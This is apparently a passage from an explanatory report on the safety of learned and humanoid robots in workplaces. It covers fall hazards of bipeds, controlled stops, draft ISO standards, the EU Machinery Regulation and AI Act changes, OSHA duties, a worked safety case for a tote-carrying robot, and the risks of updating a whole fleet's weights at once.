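NVIDIA's preview for Digit uses cameras around the site instead. The robot works normally when people are more than 2 metres away, slows down between 1 and 2 metres and makes an emergency stop below 1 metre. If it has slowed to 0.25 metres per second and someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the two will meet 0.54 seconds after the distance falls below 1 metre. In that time the cameras have to capture the person, the software has to detect them and send the command, and the robot has to stop. The example receiver alone can take a tenth of a second, because it collects commands over that period before acting on the most cautious one.

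The preview needs a 3D version of the camera software that merges several cameras into one view, and the resulting events no longer show which camera they came from. NVIDIA warns that these events therefore aren't marked as untrustworthy when one camera has a fault. This is another weakness of the preview that the trailer-loading example can avoid.

When NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, Agility had joined the inspection lab but still needed final certification from a third party. The lab was to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against standards including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, as well as TR 5469. Customers who want to remove the barriers around Digit 5 should ask for the final certificate and the miss rates that support it.

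## Why is it hard to stop a walking robot safely?

Most protections for workers rely on stopping the robot. This is easy with a fixed arm, because when a safety function cuts the power, spring-loaded brakes clamp the arm's joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power makes it fall over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop.

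Locking a walking robot's joints doesn't stop it safely, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for the engineering association IEEE (Prather and Keller, 2025), warns that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

### The energy in a fall

The energy a falling robot releases is its mass, m, times gravity, g, times the height its centre of mass drops, h. For a 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres,

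E = mgh = 70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

That robot is slightly heavier than the average current humanoid, which Prather and Keller put at 66 kilograms and 1.63 metres tall. Its fall releases almost 400 times the energy of the permitted chest contact, which is ½ × 8 × 0.63² ≈ 1.6 joules for a reduced mass of 8 kilograms moving at 0.63 metres per second.

The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. All of the 1.6 joules go into squeezing the person's chest, whereas a falling robot loses much of its energy to the floor and its own joints, and may miss the person. But the comparison leaves out what happens after the impact. A 70-kilogram robot lying on someone's chest could press with up to 690 newtons, and the limit for sustained force there is 140 newtons. A falling robot can also hit the head, which a moving robot isn't allowed to touch.

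A falling robot would hit someone standing close by before it reached full speed. The top of a falling rigid pole 1.63 metres tall moves at about 2.5 metres per second after tilting 30 degrees, and at 6.9 metres per second when it reaches the floor. A real robot usually buckles at the knees and hips, so these speeds are only a rough guide.

### Ways to stop without falling on someone

When someone presses the emergency stop on Agility's Digit, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop gently without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, while a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Digit 5 is also meant to stop or sit down when it detects people nearby, Claims Journal reports. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it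 dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Crouching helps even if the robot then falls over, because with its centre of mass at 0.4 metres, the 70-kilogram robot has only about 270 joules left to release. But crouching takes time. If it takes 1.5 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres before the robot has finished, and in NVIDIA's preview for Digit the emergency stop begins only when the person is 1 metre away. Crouching also needs power. A reserve battery would help if the main battery failed, but it wouldn't help if a knee motor failed.

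The robot could step away from the person before it sits down. But this may move it towards someone else, and Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards. Even the arm movements that help a robot balance could hit someone.

A factory can instead keep people out of the robot's reach. A 1.63-metre robot that falls like a pole can land anywhere in a circle of about 8 square metres. If it is leaning by two degrees when the power goes off, it takes about 1.5 seconds to reach the floor, and a person could walk 2.4 metres towards it in that time. The factory would therefore have to keep people about 4 metres away, which takes up about 50 square metres of floor for each robot, and more if the robot is holding a bin at arm's length.

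Lighter and shorter robots are less dangerous. A 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres releases about 200 joules, a third as much as the larger one. But factories want robots that can lift more. Digit 5 carries up to 50 pounds, compared with about 35 for the previous model. A 50-pound load that falls one metre releases 220 joules by itself.

Wheels are a simpler solution where the floor is flat. A robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power. Claims Journal describes humanoids with legs as a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines with wheels. Some wheeled robots also balance actively, and those fall when they lose power, as a biped does.

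Developers can also train a policy that helps the robot fall more safely. In simulation, they push the robot until it can't regain its balance and give a higher reward for a gentler landing, so it learns to bend its knees or land on padded parts. The reward also has to account for people nearby, because a policy that protects only the robot may learn to throw out an arm to break the fall and hit someone with it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods for handling falls among recent research trends but finds that standards lag behind the technology.

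Results from real robots are much harder to find than descriptions of the methods. Prather and Keller propose a test in which a tester destabilises the robot and records how often it recovers, how hard it lands and what position it ends up in. At the time of their report, no published standard contained a test method specifically for humanoids. The accounts of Digit's controlled stops don't include the number of attempts or falls, and makers of factory humanoids don't seem to have published such figures elsewhere.

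### Balance as a safety function

A controlled stop works only if the robot keeps its balance, so the balancing software becomes part of the safety function. This undermines the best argument for letting a learned policy control a robot, which is that a separate, simpler system can stop it whatever the policy does. A biped needs its legs both to work and to stop, and the same policy may control them in both cases. If a trained policy also performs an emergency crouch, it must meet the requirements for AI in a safety function, and any retraining could invalidate earlier stop tests.

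Performance levels don't suit this kind of function well. They depend mainly on how often components fail, but a robot can fall with every component working, because the floor is oily or someone bumped into it. Prather and Keller argue that a success rate describes balancing better than failures per hour. They recommend borrowing from the car industry, where ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't adequate for the situation.

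Walking robots would have to stop without falling almost every time. Suppose a warehouse has 150 robots and each makes ten protective stops a day. If one stop in 100 ends in a fall, the site has 15 falls a day. At one in 10,000, it has about one a week, and developers would need some 30,000 stops without a fall to show that the rate is that low. If a site-wide stop button halts 500 robots at once, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of falling, there is a 39% chance that at least one will fall.

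Engineers could use a separate controller for the crouch, one that stays the same when the policy is retrained. That controller would be easier to test, but it would still have to work from every position the policy might leave the robot in, including mid-stride with a heavy bin held out in front. A monitor would have to keep the robot within the range of movements from which it can still crouch. This is difficult on a biped because its stopping time changes during each stride.

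### Stopping halfway through a job

Even a robot that never falls can cause harm by stopping at the wrong moment. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, considers what a robot should do when its permission to act is withdrawn partway through a task, and recommends approving an "exit state" in advance. For a robot that moves bins from a shelf to a conveyor, the plan might look like this invented example:

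| Moment when permission ends | Exit |
|---|---|
| Reaching for the bin | Pull the hands back and sit |
| Bin halfway off the shelf | Push it back, let go and sit |
| Walking with the bin | Stop, put it on the floor and sit |
| Bin halfway onto the conveyor | Finish placing it, step back and sit |

Freezing is a bad choice in all four rows, and so is letting go immediately in the last three. A gripper that holds on when it loses power keeps a fixed arm from dropping a bin, but a biped falls with the bin still in its grip.

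Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. A supervisor might cancel an order while the robot is working properly and nobody is near it, which leaves time for an orderly exit. If a person is about to walk into the robot, it may only have time to crouch with the bin. Even if placing the last bin would be safe, somebody has to decide whether the robot may do it after its permission has ended. Common control schemes such as PackML, for packaging machines, and ISA-88, for batch processes, may already define suitable exits, but engineers need to check that these exits cover every step.

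To test the plan, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. But random tests can miss short critical moments. If a one-minute job includes half a second in which stopping would tip the robot over, each test has a one in 120 chance of landing in that half second, and it takes about 360 tests to be 95% sure that at least one does. It makes sense to test the lifts and handovers deliberately as well.

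### Draft standards for robots that balance

No published ISO standard deals with these problems in factories. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

ISO's pages list ISO 26058-1 and ISO 25785-1 as drafts as of June 2026, and neither seems to have advanced since. ISO 26058-1 also explicitly excludes robots that balance actively. Some articles nevertheless give the impression that the gap in standards has closed. Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, writes that the two "have been developed" and names both as standards for dynamically stable robots.

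| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | Committee draft, stage 30.20: consultation has started |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots, except industrial trucks | Working draft, stage 20.60: comment period has closed |
| R15.108 | Challenges of two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots | American technical report, which informs but sets no requirements |
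| R15.08-1 | Industrial mobile robots in general | American standard from 2020, renewed in 2026 |

ISO's stage codes reach 60.60 when a standard is published, so both drafts are still far from publication. According to ISO's page, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person steers remotely. It also excludes work in freezers or explosive atmospheres and the handling of dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, will follow.

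*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a member of the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. On that schedule, publication would come in about mid-2028. The Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) reports that European standards bodies are preparing the same text in connection with the EU's Machinery Regulation.

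ISO 26058-1 is at an earlier stage. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, a page from the Albanian standards body DPS, dates that stage to 18 December 2025. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* excludes balancing robots from its scope and refers readers to the ISO 25785-1 project instead.

The American R15.08-1 is the only safety standard Prather and Keller found that doesn't exclude robots like Digit. But its stability requirements cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the robot's base. The 2026 renewal of the standard, ANSI/A3's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020), made no technical changes, so the gap remains.

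### China's programme

China is planning standards on a much larger scale. In August 2026, its industry ministry published a draft guideline for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, with comments open until 23 September. Xinhua reports that the standards would cover subjects including test methods, capability grades and safety governance. For factories, the draft proposes requirements on what the robots can do and how well they adapt to their surroundings. The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards.

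On 2 December the ministry went further and announced plans for nine mandatory national standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that comments are open from 3 to 9 December. The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so manufacturers have no rules to follow yet. The mechanical standard could cover falls, but their report describes only the ethics standard in detail.

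### Barriers now, promises for 2027

For now, factories mostly deal with the problem by keeping people away. Claims Journal gives each Digit's plexiglass enclosure as 10 by 20. If those are feet, 150 enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. The walls have to be strong enough to stop a falling robot, or far enough away that it can't reach them.

*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics on safety for Digit 5, the barrier-free model due in 2027. They plan to add a handheld device that lets a supervisor stop the robot, and safety systems that extend beyond its own sensors. A second way to trigger a stop is useful if Digit fails to detect someone, but the robot still has to get down without falling.

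Other makers have similar plans. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by April 2028, and names Boston Dynamics and 1X alongside Agility. That date is a few months before ISO 25785-1 is due and about a year after Digit 5 should reach its first customers. Koetsier warns that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles the rare, messy situations that decide whether it is safe. Erikk Cass, of the AI data company iMerit, argues in the same article that a company earns trust by showing that its robots keep learning from unexpected situations and failures.

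## What must be shown before and after learned robots work near people?

European law puts most of the burden of proof on a robot's maker, who has to show that the robot is safe before selling it. American law puts more of it on the employer, who has to keep the workplace free of serious hazards. Neither sets a maximum failure rate for a learned controller, so makers and employers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

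### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a robot, a manufacturer must assess and reduce its risks, compile technical documentation and attach the CE mark. A company that builds robots for its own use, as Amazon does, has the same duties. Robots that reached the EU market before 20 January 2027 only have to meet the old directive.

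Several of the requirements affect learned robots directly:

- The control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must keep it within a defined task and movement space. That is hard to square with a robot that accepts any instruction in words.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.
- Losing a network connection must not create a hazard. On its face, this rules out the default setting in NVIDIA's example receiver for Halos, which takes almost a minute to report a lost connection.
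- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. A biped would then fall over, so its maker would presumably use a separate rule that lets the power stay on if the control system monitors the stop.
- Designers must avoid a work rate that the machine determines. Faster work probably explains some of the strains at Amazon's robotic warehouses.

The regulation covers design and sale. EU workplace safety directives also require employers to assess the risks to their workers and provide equipment that suits the job.

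### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as training data, human oversight, logging and accuracy. Many AI safety components in machines would have had to meet both these requirements and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed this double obligation on 27 July 2026, before the high-risk requirements took effect. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

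The argument for the change is that two sets of rules for one device waste effort and can conflict. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives two examples, an anti-collision device and a camera system that detects people. Their makers might have needed separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation.

In the meantime, makers must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements from January 2027. They may also use standards written for the AI Act. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, a system that meets the AI Act standards will count as meeting the regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This is of limited help for now, because the Commission hasn't yet added those requirements.

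Trade unions oppose the change. In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until 2028, and that standards can set out how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace one. The ETUC describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. It adds that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The 2026 law lists several of these, such as letting companies assess AI risks within their existing procedures.

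The ETUC is right that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will contain. But machinery would have had to wait until 2028 anyway, because the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Giving machinery separate requirements does risk further delay, because they depend on the Commission finishing on time and on the European Parliament and member states not objecting, whereas the AI Act's requirements will take effect automatically.

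The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data about their software's safety decisions, and it requires the data to be kept for a year. The ETUC therefore also overstates the gap when it writes that the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. However, these records may be used only to show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies, so this rule would give the forklift driver in the ETUC's example no right to see them.

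The unions also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like that brake. The 2026 law excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. Emergency braking should therefore still count, as should a detector that a vendor sells mainly as a way to avoid false stops.

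### Which learned components need an outside assessor?

Makers of most machines carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in Parts A and B of an annex. Products in Part A must always be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved for this work. Makers of products in Part B can do the assessment themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, as the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm.

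Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. A great deal then depends on whether a frozen model, one that stopped learning before the sale, counts as self-evolving:

| Set-up | If frozen models count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
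| Learned policy with no safety function, plus a conventional safety system | Maker assesses the robot | Maker assesses the robot |
| Learned person detector, sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Learned person detector that a robot maker builds into its own robot | Notified body, for the detector only | Probably the maker |

A robot can therefore run on a very large learned policy without outside assessment if the policy has no safety function. Even for a built-in detector, the notified body examines only the embedded system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

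The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers frozen models, because their unpredictability comes from having learned their behaviour at all. Intertek is a testing company that sells assessments of AI systems, so it stands to gain from a broad reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, which implies that a system could have one without the other.

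The wording supports the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if it covered every trained model. Makers must also assess hazards that could arise over a machine's life as its behaviour evolves in the way they intended, and a frozen model doesn't evolve. But the purpose of Part A supports the broad reading. One reason for listing a product there is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and a detector that can no longer learn is still hard to assess.

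The Commission is writing a guide that could settle the matter in practice, although it won't be legally binding. By 11 November 2026 it had released four draft chapters, but the editors had not fully approved the one on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until the guide appears, the safer choice for makers of learned detectors is to go to a notified body.

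The answer may also determine whether the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, due in 2028, apply. Under the Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment, so if a frozen, built-in detector needs no notified body, it may be exempt.

### OSHA and the voluntary standards

The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for robots, and OSHA doesn't approve them before employers put them to work. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking off their power during maintenance, and on the general duty clause of the 1970 law that created the agency. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To penalise an employer under it, OSHA generally has to show four things:

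- The hazard existed in the workplace.
- The employer or its industry recognised it.
- It was likely to cause death or serious harm.
- A feasible way to remove or reduce it was available.

Voluntary standards matter mainly as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard and had a practical way to control it. Ignoring the robot standard R15.06 isn't illegal in itself, but if a robot injures someone, OSHA can use the standard as evidence of both. This works better for a missing fence than for a detector that misses people in rain gear, because there may be no standard yet that mentions the detector's problem.

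The American robot safety standards now have parts for employers as well as for manufacturers and integrators. According to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026), American and Canadian experts together wrote R15.06 Part 3, which covers what ISO's robot standards leave out about using robots. Robotics and Automation News (2026) lists Part 3's subjects as operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices.

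R15.08-3, published in April 2026, does the same for mobile robots. According to ANSI, Part 1 of the series is for the manufacturer, Part 2 covers robots and fleets adapted to a particular site, and Part 3 sets out the user's responsibilities. A3 (2026) says Part 3 emphasises risk assessment and "management of change" for both the robots' job and the place where they work.

To meet these responsibilities, an employer that buys a compliant robot still needs to know what conditions the vendor assumed, check that its own site matches them, and put someone in charge of approving changes. When a supervisor wants to move a rack or add a product line, the person who approves changes has to find out whether the robots' risk assessment still holds.

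### A safety case for a tote-carrying robot

Engineers can organise this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. They begin with a main claim, divide it into a subclaim for each hazard, and attach evidence to every subclaim. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor OSHA requires a document by that name, but its contents overlap heavily with the risk assessment and technical documentation that makers need anyway.

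A hypothetical wheeled robot with an arm lifts totes (plastic bins) off warehouse shelves and drives them to packing tables, in aisles where people also pick goods by hand. A learned policy controls the driving and the grip. A conventional laser scanner near the floor stops the robot if someone is in its way. The shelves are open at the back, so a picker in the next aisle can reach through towards the same tote. The scanner can't detect a hand at that height, so a camera with a learned detector has to stop the arm.

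The main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe to carry totes in aisles 1 to 6 while pickers work there. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition, for instance that every safety function reaches its required performance level and any contact stays within the limits for force and pressure. The claim holds only under stated operating conditions:

- The robot drives at up to 1 metre per second and carries up to 15 kilograms, with no blades, chemicals or hot goods.
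- The floor is dry, the lights are on, and the aisles are at least 2.4 metres wide.
- Everyone in the aisles has had training, and forklifts and visitors stay out.
- The policy, the detector and the safety settings are the versions named in the safety case.

| Hazard | Subclaim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into a picker | It stops before reaching anyone who walks into its path | Scanner's PL d certificate; stopping distances measured with a full load | A worn or wet floor |
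| Robot pins a picker against a rack | Half a metre of clearance beside every route | Site measurements | Someone moves a rack |
| Tote falls during a hard stop | It stays on the robot | 300 hard stops without a fall | A cracked tote or an uneven load |
| Arm crushes a hand against a shelf | The detector stops the arm in time | Staged tests with hands in the shelf | Gloves, dark sleeves or poor light |
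| Robot restarts while someone clears a jam | It can't move until that person has left and reset it | Tests of the reset; training records; spot checks | People skip the procedure |
| Pickers strain themselves keeping up | Managers cap the work rate | Pick rates and injury records | Pressure in busy periods |

Most of this evidence is of a familiar kind. The detector needs a different method because it learned its behaviour from examples. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published one in 2021 called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which for this detector might look as follows:

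1. **Scope.** Engineers decide what the robot's safety requires of the detector. Here, the arm must stop before it touches a hand.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure. For example, the detector must report any hand within 60 centimetres of the gripper in a tenth of a second, gloved or bare, in all the lighting found in those aisles.
3. **Data.** They collect images and check that these are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep the images for training apart from those for the final tests.
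4. **Training.** They train the model, record the choices they made and why, and run their own tests.
5. **Verification.** They test the finished model against the requirements, using data that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment.** They install the detector in the robot, test the two together, and plan for wrong outputs and for conditions outside the stated ones.

Each stage adds part of the argument and its supporting evidence, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. For instance, if the detector misses hands in orange gloves, the engineers may need new images, or they may find that the requirement omitted colour.

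AMLAS covers only the learned component. It starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole robot, so it can't reveal that somebody forgot a hazard. The guidance also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it suits a person detector better than a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The detector is the weakest part of this safety case. Even if it catches all 900 reaches into the shelf that engineers stage, its true miss rate could be as high as one in 300. If pickers reach towards the moving arm five times a day, 250 days a year, that rate would mean about four missed hands a year for each robot. To show that the detector would miss fewer than one hand per robot in ten years, the engineers would need about 37,500 staged reaches without a miss, and they would have to repeat them for each new version of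 the detector.

A sheet of wire mesh on the back of the shelves would remove the hazard. If pickers need to reach through, the arm could slow down at the shelf to a speed and force that keep any contact, including a trapped hand, within the limits. The detector would then be an extra safeguard, and a miss would matter much less. Once that is fixed, the weakest safeguard is probably the procedure for clearing jams, because it relies on people following it when they are in a hurry.

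### Watching the robot at work

Tests before deployment can't cover everything pickers do in a year, so a cautious employer would introduce the robots in steps. The detector could first run beside the pickers without a moving arm, while staff compare its output with video. A few robots could then work at reduced speed with an observer present, then at full speed on one shift, and finally across the site. The employer should decide beforehand what result would stop the rollout, because a bad week is tempting to explain away once the robots are in place.

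Injuries are too rare to guide these decisions, but near misses are more common. The site could count hard stops with a person within half a metre, totes dropped in occupied aisles, and close calls that workers report. Suppose the robots normally have two near misses per 1,000 hours. Fifty robots working 16 hours a day reach 5,000 hours in just over six days and should have about ten near misses by then. If managers halt the rollout at 16 or more, they will halt it about 5% of the time when the rate has not changed and about 84% of the time when it has doubled. The same test for injuries, at a normal rate of one per million hours, would take 10 million hours.

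Reviewing a random sample of video from separate cameras would reveal some close calls that the robot's log misses. Workers would report others if doing so didn't get them into trouble or count against their pick rate.

American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also endangers people, the manufacturer must inform the national authorities immediately.

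Changes at the site can make earlier evidence out of date even if nothing has gone wrong. For the tote robot, a plan for managing change might look like this:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Someone moves a rack or narrows an aisle | Clearances, blind corners and scanner fields |
| The totes hold heavier or sharper goods | Stopping distance, falling loads and contact limits |
| Temporary staff join for a busy period | Training, clothing the detector hasn't been tested on, and work rate |
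| New weights for the policy | Dropped totes, jams and hard stops; the tests of the scanner still hold if speed, load and braking stay within the same limits |
| New weights for the detector | All the verification and deployment tests |

### Updating a whole fleet overnight

Machinery law developed around machines that stay much as their makers installed them. If an inspector approves a press in January, it will normally be the same in June, and anything bolted onto it since then will leave visible traces. But a robot maker can replace the weights in 1,000 robots overnight without changing how the robots look.

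Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change to a machine can be a "substantial modification". A company that makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. The definition covers only changes that the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. The change must also create a hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires either new guards or protective devices together with changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If a warehouse retrains a policy on its own goods, that could meet the definition. A manufacturer's planned monthly update probably wouldn't, even if the new weights made the robot brake later.

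Manufacturers must keep their products in conformity when they change the design. If a notified body has approved a learned detector, the manufacturer must also tell it about changes that could affect the approval. The approval certificate can last up to five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. A detector updated monthly would go through 60 versions in that time. Repeating the full assessment for each version is hardly practical, but without it the certificate would cover a model that robots no longer run.

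The rules on records have a similar weakness. Machines must be able to log which versions of their safety software were uploaded after the sale, and keep each entry for five years. A policy that only does the task may not count as safety software. The machine must also collect evidence of any other change to its software, but this may not be enough to work out which weights were running when someone was hurt. Manufacturers can easily avoid the problem by keeping every version of the weights and logging when each robot received them.

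Updating every robot at once also removes the chance to catch a fault early. If new weights caused a dangerous movement once in 500 hours of operation, a fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would make that movement about 32 times on the first day. If only 20 robots had the update, the movement would happen about once every day and a half, and engineers could withdraw the update after the first report.

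Assessors could approve a plan for changes instead of each change. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical devices that use AI describe future updates in advance, along with the tests each must pass. A robot maker could define the limits the robot must stay within when it runs new weights, the test set the weights must pass and the conditions for going back to the old version. The Machinery Regulation's exception for changes planned by the manufacturer leaves some room for this, although a plan as vague as "we will improve the model" shouldn't qualify.

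In the United States, OSHA's general duty falls on the employer, but the vendor decides when the model's weights change. An employer that doesn't know about an update can't reassess the risk. The employer's contract with the vendor should therefore require notice of every update, a description of what changed, and the right to delay the update until the site has tested it. Because delaying a security fix is also risky, vendors should release security fixes separately from new weights.
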